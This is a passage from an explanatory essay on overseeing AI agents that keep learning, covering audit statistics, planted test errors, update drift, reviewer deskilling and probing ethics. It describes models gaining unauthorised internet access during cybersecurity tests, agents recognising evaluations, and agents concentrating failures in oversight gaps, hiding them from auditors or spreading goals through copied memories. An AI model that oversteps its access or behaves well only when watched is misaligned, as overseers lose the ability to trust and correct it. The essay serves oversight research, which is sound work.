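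Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually has to take fatal risks. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible from its current position in every environment of a given class. Here the class includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, even those with random events.

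Suppose an agent has never pulled a certain lever. In one environment the lever destroys the agent, and in another it brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's data are the same in both until it pulls the lever. To guarantee that it approaches the best performance in both environments, the agent must pull the lever at some point, because otherwise it falls short in the rewarding one. A few harmless pulls wouldn't be enough, because in other environments the reward comes only after many more attempts, or only at a later date.

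Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, which roughly means losing the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent isn't already approaching the maximum possible reward, which would leave it no reason to look for anything better. A destroyed agent can still meet the definition of optimality, because once it is in a trap that no policy can escape, no policy could perform better there.

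A common reply is to assume that an agent can recover from every mistake, which theorists call ergodicity. Exploration then carries no permanent risk in theory, but a real agent can still make mistakes it cannot recover from. Cohen and colleagues criticise reinforcement-learning research for relying on this assumption.

Another reply is that the guarantee covers too many environments. A robot designer has good reason to dismiss the idea that driving off a cliff brings unlimited reward. An agent with that knowledge doesn't have to test the cliff, and it loses its guarantee only in environments the designer considers absurd. This reply is convincing for familiar dangers but less so for new ones, where nobody knows which possibilities to dismiss.

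The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will try something fatal. It applies to an agent that runs forever, so an agent with a short task may finish long before it does. This is little reassurance if its developer runs millions of copies, or if the harm falls on other people and outlasts the agent.

The best response is to aim for less than asymptotic optimality. Saligrama's safe controllers do this when they allow regret to grow in proportion to time. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does so more often when it expects to learn more, and in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee doesn't need to try everything, but it is only as safe as its mentor and may never discover a good action that the mentor wouldn't take.

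### What is missing for language-model agents

Most of these methods need someone to describe the dangerous states in advance. A quadrotor is safe if it is outside the obstacles, and a heating network is safe if its temperature and power are within limits. Harm from a language-model agent has no agreed description of this kind. Sending a list of salaries may be routine if the recipient works in payroll and a serious breach if not. A developer can limit measurable things such as the number of files deleted or money spent, but a safety guarantee would then cover only those limits.

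The set of plausible models is just as hard to write down. The quadrotor's planner considers every drag coefficient in a known range, but an agent that answers emails is uncertain about what the user meant, who else will read the reply and how they will react. Nobody has a list of models that is sure to include the true one, and a guarantee that covers every model on an incomplete list may not hold in practice. Disturbances also have no known limit when some of the people who write to the agent are trying to mislead it.

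Agents also often lack a safe fallback, because even doing nothing can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave both the old and the new version unusable, and one that refuses to answer an urgent medical question may do harm. The right fallback depends on what the agent has already done, so its developer can't check one response and use it everywhere.

Coding agents come closest to meeting the assumptions. A developer can give an agent a disposable copy of a codebase without network access, let it try anything and restore the copy afterwards. Commitment comes when someone releases the code to users or the agent gains access to real data. Tests on the copy can provide plenty of evidence about whether the code runs but much less about how users will respond, and some of that evidence appears only after release.

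## What does this suggest for the people who oversee learning agents?

A person who oversees a learning agent is also an estimator, who judges how often and where the agent fails from the work they see. The agent's habits largely determine what that work is. If a coding agent stops editing a difficult part of a codebase, its reviewer gets no new evidence of how it would handle that part, and the record shows no new failures there. Most remedies that control engineers use against lost excitation have a counterpart in oversight, although there is little evidence for some of them.

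### Two explanations for the same record

Suppose a reviewer checks every action an agent proposes and never rejects a good one. Then

rejection rate = failure rate × detection rate

where the detection rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time, with a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of failures, produces a rejection rate of 0.9 per cent. So does an agent that fails 3 per cent of the time with a reviewer who catches 30 per cent. The rejection records look the same, as plants P and Q do at a gain of 0.7, but the inattentive reviewer lets through 21 times as many failures.

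A falling rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have started approving actions without reading them. A manager who assumes the agent has improved will probably cut back on reviews, which leaves even less evidence to correct the assumption.

### What 3,000 clean audits establish

In a random audit, someone draws a sample of finished tasks and examines each one thoroughly. The sample should include work that a reviewer or an automated monitor has already approved, because otherwise nobody finds out what those checks miss.

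If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean audits, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the auditors catch only 80 per cent of failures, the limit rises to about 0.125 per cent.

This limit applies to the mix of tasks in the sample as a whole. For a particular kind of situation, the evidence depends on how often the situation comes up:

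| Share of all tasks | Expected number in 3,000 audits | Chance that the sample contains none | Upper limit on the failure rate in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | Practically zero | 1% |
| 1% | 30 | Practically zero | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% | Usually none |

An agent that always fails in the rarest of these situations, and nowhere else, has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 audits. If it handles a million tasks a month, it will fail 100 of them. If a new group of customers then raises the situation's share of tasks to 1 per cent, the agent will fail 10,000 times a month. Its overall failure rate will be ten times the audited limit, although the agent has not changed.

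An overseer who knows which situations matter can sample them separately. Dividing 3,000 audits equally among ten kinds of task gives 300 of each, enough to put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate in each. This doesn't help with situations that nobody has identified.

A large sample can also come from an incomplete list. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan had missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

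Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others at least as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a one in 40,000 chance of including any of them. Random audits are good at measuring common failures, but finding very rare ones requires a targeted search. Such a search finds only what its criteria cover, and a reviewer built on a similar model may overlook the same things as the agent.

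### Updates and memories make audits out of date

An audit describes the agent as it was when it did the audited work, and each update makes the audit less relevant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests before release. CodeBot then learns from security researchers who have legitimate reasons to discuss software vulnerabilities. Within six months it knows more about exploiting them than it did when tested, although nobody intended this.

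Repeating the whole audit after every update is rarely practical. If each review takes five minutes, 3,000 reviews take 250 hours. For an agent that changes every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, 50 people would have to review around the clock to keep up.

An overseer could instead give older audits less weight. If each update reduces the weight of all earlier audits by a tenth, 300 new audits per version keep the effective total at about 3,000, and five people are enough. But the one-tenth reduction is a guess about how much each update changes the agent. Like an estimator's forgetting factor, it can discount old data too slowly after a large change and needlessly when little has changed.

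Memory makes the problem harder, because an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in a 2026 series on continual learning, argues that developers will lose what it calls the last-mover advantage. They can now finish training a model, test it in thousands of scenarios and release that same model. An agent that keeps learning will learn some things after those tests.

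The essay considers whether auditors could give an agent artificial memories before release. Auditors might be able to produce enough memories, but reproducing months of events in which each memory influenced the next would be much harder. The alternatives are to audit the agent regularly after release, which is expensive, or to test it without such memories and hope that the results still hold after release. The essay expresses cautious optimism about the last option if the memories are text and can't move the agent far from the version that auditors tested.

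The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied supports the essay's concern. A test before release would have missed its sudden change, because the memory of the highly rated refund didn't exist yet. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for security threats that build up across sessions.

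Memories can also help overseers if people can read them. Like drifting parameter estimates in an adaptive controller, a note such as "refunds earn high ratings" could reveal a problem before a customer asks for an unreasonable refund. According to the essay, developers could also correct failures sooner by training the agent as it works, and an honest agent could explain its past actions better if it had a record of them.

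However, readable notes don't fully record what drives an agent, because it may ignore a note or act on something it never wrote down. The essay also warns that text memories are easy to copy, so an agent could pass on undesirable goals by starting new agents with the same files.

### Planting errors for the reviewer to find

Airports can measure a reviewer's detection rate. Screeners who inspect X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener then learns whether they found it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

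Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 images judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic, because of a visual flaw or because the threat was somewhere no attacker would hide it. If screeners caught all of those, their detection rate on the realistic images would be only about 82 per cent.

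The method provides a usable measurement, but its effect on detecting real threats is less certain. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that more frequent targets and feedback should improve detection, though their study measures how realistic the images are.

The same approach could separate an agent's failure rate from its reviewer's detection rate. Suppose one proposed action in 2,000 is bad and a reviewer checks 200 a day. The reviewer meets a bad action about once in ten working days, which is too rarely to measure the detection rate. If the developer plants four bad actions a day among those the reviewer checks, the reviewer will have checked 80 planted actions after 20 working days. A reviewer with a 90 per cent detection rate would catch about 72, and one with a 30 per cent rate would catch about 24.

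The software has to block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it, and should tell the reviewer straight away that it was a test. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches an obvious command to delete a database may still miss a subtly wrong access permission. The developer can make the errors more realistic by adapting failures found in random audits.

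### Testing rare situations on a schedule

Random audits supply too few examples of rare situations, so an overseer has to create them. The agent would have to handle about a million ordinary tasks to produce 100 examples of a situation that arises once in 10,000 tasks. A team could write 100 test cases in a few days and run them after every update. These test cases are the counterpart of an injected signal, but the team can run them on a copy of the agent, away from users.

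The agent shouldn't learn from the tests. If the copy keeps its memories of a test and shares them with the working agent, later results may show only that the agent remembers the answers. Discarding the copy's memories after each test prevents this, and replacing some test cases each month helps protect against answers reaching the agent in other ways.

The main evidence for such tests comes from the studies of forgetting. Regular tests on saved screens would have revealed the swings that Saunders and colleagues found in a Pong agent's probability of a catastrophic action. It is less clear how well this works for language-model agents, because the rare situations they face are harder to reproduce. A saved screen from Pong contains nearly everything the agent needs, while a difficult conversation with a customer may depend on weeks of earlier messages.

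### Pausing, limiting and reversing updates

As in adaptive control, a developer could pause updates when recent data contain too few examples of important situations. Switching off learning greatly reduced the dangerous attempts in Pong, but an agent that has stopped learning can't adapt to real changes. If stored examples of the missing situations are still accurate, mixing them into the next update may work better.

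A pause has to cover every part of the agent that learns. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes between information that builds up within a session, a store that lasts across sessions, and changes to the system's parameters. Freezing the weights stops only the parameter changes, so the customer-service agent would still have learned from its refund.

When updates go ahead, the developer can limit how much each one changes the agent. If a new version gives a different outcome from the audited version on at most a fraction δ of tasks, its failure rate is at most δ higher than the audited version's. An overseer can check this by running both versions on the same recorded tasks. If about 6,000 comparisons show no meaningful difference, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that δ is below 0.05 per cent. Software can do most of the comparing, but someone must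 define which differences matter when the output is text.

Small changes can still add up: twenty updates that each alter 0.05 per cent of outcomes could raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, even though each version looks almost identical to the one before. The overseer should therefore compare every new version with the last fully audited one, as well as with its immediate predecessor. The comparison should include tasks unrelated to the update's purpose, because training that changes one tendency can also affect a seemingly unrelated one.

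If a comparison goes badly, the developer can restore the earlier version. The weights, notes and tools must all come from the same date, because combining old weights with new notes would create an agent that nobody has tested. But restoring a version can't recall an email the agent has sent or remove a lesson it has shared with other agents. It is safer to hold back an update until a monitor has approved the work it came from. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, this would not cause a large loss of capability. A later essay in the series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, identifies human control over updates and readable memories as the two properties that most affect the risk.

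The same monitor can become a training signal by accident. If an agent sees the monitor's scores for its work and learns from them, it is in effect training to get past the monitor. A developer who wants to correct failures as well as measure them should keep some audits out of training.

### Warning signs of lost variety

Coverage is the easiest warning sign to compute. An overseer sorts recent tasks into types and records how many of each type the agent has handled, what it did, and when each type last appeared. Overall rates are not enough because they can hide a change in one uncommon situation, as with Cursor Tab.

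Overseers can also use coverage to estimate roughly how likely the next task is to be of a type not yet seen. The estimate is the share of past tasks that were the only ones of their type. If 50 of the last 10,000 tasks were the only ones of their type, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely the overseer divides the types, and it assumes that future tasks come from the same mix.

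In a small adaptive controller, the best warning is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, which measures how much information the data provide about the least-tested direction. This doesn't carry over directly to a large network. For a model with seven billion parameters, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and need roughly 100 million terabytes of storage. Its smallest eigenvalue would also be useless as an alarm, because it would be zero even if the data were varied. A million examples with one measured outcome each can inform at most a million of the seven billion directions.

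A developer can instead use the network's last hidden layer, as Moalla and colleagues did when they counted its active dimensions. With 4,096 outputs, the matrix has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can find all its eigenvalues in under a minute. More useful still is to ask how much recent data reveal about a particular danger, using the formula that Su and colleagues applied to unfamiliar videos. If φ is the list of last-layer outputs for a saved dangerous case and M is the information matrix of recent data, then

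φᵀM⁻¹φ

is proportional to the variance of a prediction for that case, if only the final layer is uncertain. In practice, the developer adds a small constant to M so that it has an inverse. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 means that the standard error has grown tenfold, and that it is time to test the case or add examples of it.

This measure can give false reassurance if the network's representation has collapsed. When the last layer produces the same outputs for a dangerous case and a common harmless one, the harmless examples seem to provide plenty of information about the danger, even though that layer no longer distinguishes the two cases. The developer also needs to track the number of active dimensions and keep testing the agent's behaviour directly. People who use an agent without access to its internal outputs can rely only on coverage and behaviour.

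### People who rarely intervene

An overseer who seldom has to correct an agent may lose the skill to do so. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths. After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

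Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, so the doctors did not clearly do better with it than they had beforehand.

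The study was observational, and other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the second period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The fall was also larger among the five women (15.1 points) than among the fourteen men (2.9 points), though that difference on its own could be due to chance.

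A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

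| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, outside that interval. This is fairly strong evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss or one limited to growths under 5 mm. The less experienced doctors may also have improved with practice during the trial, which could hide some loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

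Both studies are about doctors who carried out every examination themselves. A person who only approves an agent's work gets much less practice, so the risk could be greater, but neither study measures that risk. A sensible precaution is to have overseers complete some tasks, for example one in 20, before they see the agent's answer. They then keep practising, and their answers can reveal good options that the agent never proposes.

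### Tests that an agent can recognise

A test that an agent can recognise reveals only how it behaves when tested. An agent that is always safe and one that is safe only during recognised tests produce the same results, however many tests the overseer runs. In the worst case, the agent never fails a test it recognises. If it recognises a share r of tests and fails a share p of real tasks, its failure rate in tests is

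(1 − r)·p

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on p is 0.1 per cent if the agent recognises none of them, 1 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent, and 10 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no upper limit on p.

In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model could have considered this without behaving differently. A model might also have the same suspicion during real work, in which case the test could still be representative.

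Evidence about behaviour is harder to get. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's own audits of the model. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, tools that read the model's internal state linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An overseer needs that information to adjust the results.

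The most reliable response is to examine real work after the agent has finished it, because the agent then has no test to recognise. Recorded tasks from real users also make more convincing tests than invented ones. Telling an agent that any task might be a test is less attractive, since it could then treat real work as a simulation. The Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents had been told they were in a simulation.

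### Plants do not have goals

One objection to borrowing from control theory is that an agent, unlike a control system's plant, might behave well in order to pass an inspection if it had learned that passing leads to more freedom or a better reward. Uniform data leave gaps whether or not the agent has its own goal, but a goal could concentrate the agent's failures in those gaps.

This changes which oversight methods to trust. A random audit remains valid if the overseer chooses the sample after the work is complete, since the agent can't know in advance which tasks to do well. The agent could still try to hide its failures from the auditor, so the auditor's detection rate matters more. Estimates of that rate based on planted errors may be too high, because the people who wrote the errors didn't try to hide them as carefully as the agent might. Scheduled tests become the least reliable, because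 an agent can learn what they look like.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's goals could also drift. The agent could absorb the incentives of its job, as people paid by the hour can become less honest about their time. It could reflect on a conflict between two of its goals and save its conclusion. Or it could pick up goals from other agents through a shared memory. These are arguments about what future agents might do, and according to the essay, better training will probably make an agent's values harder to override. Still, they give an overseer a reason to include conflicts between goals in regular tests and to read what the agent has recorded about its own goals.

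### What probing costs users

Probing a live system uses people's time and sometimes gives them worse results. If an agent handles a million requests a month and probes 1 per cent of them, 10,000 requests get a response that the agent didn't consider best. An unwanted code suggestion takes a second to dismiss, but bad advice about a medicine can do lasting harm. The value of the information to future users doesn't by itself justify doing this to someone who hasn't agreed to it.

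The colonoscopy studies show how researchers handle a milder version of the problem. In the Polish trial, patients did not have to consent to having AI switched on or off. The reasons given were that the device had routine approval and was minimally invasive, the trial aimed to improve screening quality, and examinations with and without AI were both normal practice. In Norway, patients received written information and could opt out of the registry that supplied the data, while the doctors gave informed consent.

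The same reasoning could support varying an agent's choice between two acceptable responses, if users know this happens and can opt out. It doesn't support giving someone a response that the developer expects to harm them. For high-stakes questions, overseers should first use recorded work, tests on a copy of the agent, and paid volunteers. Recorded work still raises privacy concerns, since auditors may read private conversations.

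Live probes can also burden some users more than others. To collect 100 examples in ten days from a group that makes only ten requests a day, a developer has to probe every request. People in unusual situations have the most to gain from better evidence, but they would also bear most of the burden of providing it. A developer can ease that burden by probing small groups over a longer period or by paying people in those groups to take part in tests.
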